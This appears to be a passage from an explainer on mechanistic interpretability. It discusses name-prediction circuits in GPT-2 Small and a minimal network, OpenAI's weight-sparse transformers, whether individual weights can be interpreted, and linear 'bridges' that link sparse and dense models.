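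GPT-2 Small's circuit could be longer because the model handles more varied sentences, and not only because it had to learn other tasks. Adhikari also trained a two-layer network with one head per layer. Its second layer mainly used the first layer's output to decide where to attend, which is closer to GPT-2 Small's method. Adding sentence variety and other tasks one at a time would help show which makes the longer circuit necessary.

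For now, the minimal network shows what is enough to solve the simplified task. It gives us little reason to expect a language model to use the same mechanism, even though both can output the right name.

### Making the language model simpler

Another approach is to train language models that are easier to understand, such as OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that, for a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss on training text.

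The researchers also tested whether the sparse model needs these circuits by removing a circuit's few parts and leaving the rest of the network intact. The model then did much worse on the task, which rules out its having many backup copies that work equally well.

But matching models by their loss doesn't account for their size. Because of their extra neurons, the sparse models can be much larger than a dense model that predicts text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes them as keeping "some language modeling capability". Small circuits for simple behaviours also don't show that the method would work for a model that can write long programs or do research.

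Individual connections seem easier to understand in sparse models. The 2026 paper examined single weights in two sparse models, one trained on code and the other on simple stories, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted one at a time. This fraction was far higher than in dense models such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia. The zeros don't need interpreting, so together with the interpretable weights they make up a large share of the sparse models' parameters. Many weights in a dense model are hard to explain separately because each may contribute to several circuits.

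These results don't show that ordinary dense models contain the same circuits. To connect the two kinds of model, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. Each bridge is a linear map that converts one model's activations into the other's. The training requires that text prediction still works when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the dense one.

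If the bridges work well, a researcher could find a feature in the sparse model, convert it into a direction in the dense model and test whether changing it has the predicted effect. A successful test would be much better evidence than similar behaviour alone. It wouldn't show that the layers between two bridges do the same calculation in both models, because they could turn the same inputs into the same outputs in different ways. To check that, researchers would also need to intervene on the steps inside those layers.
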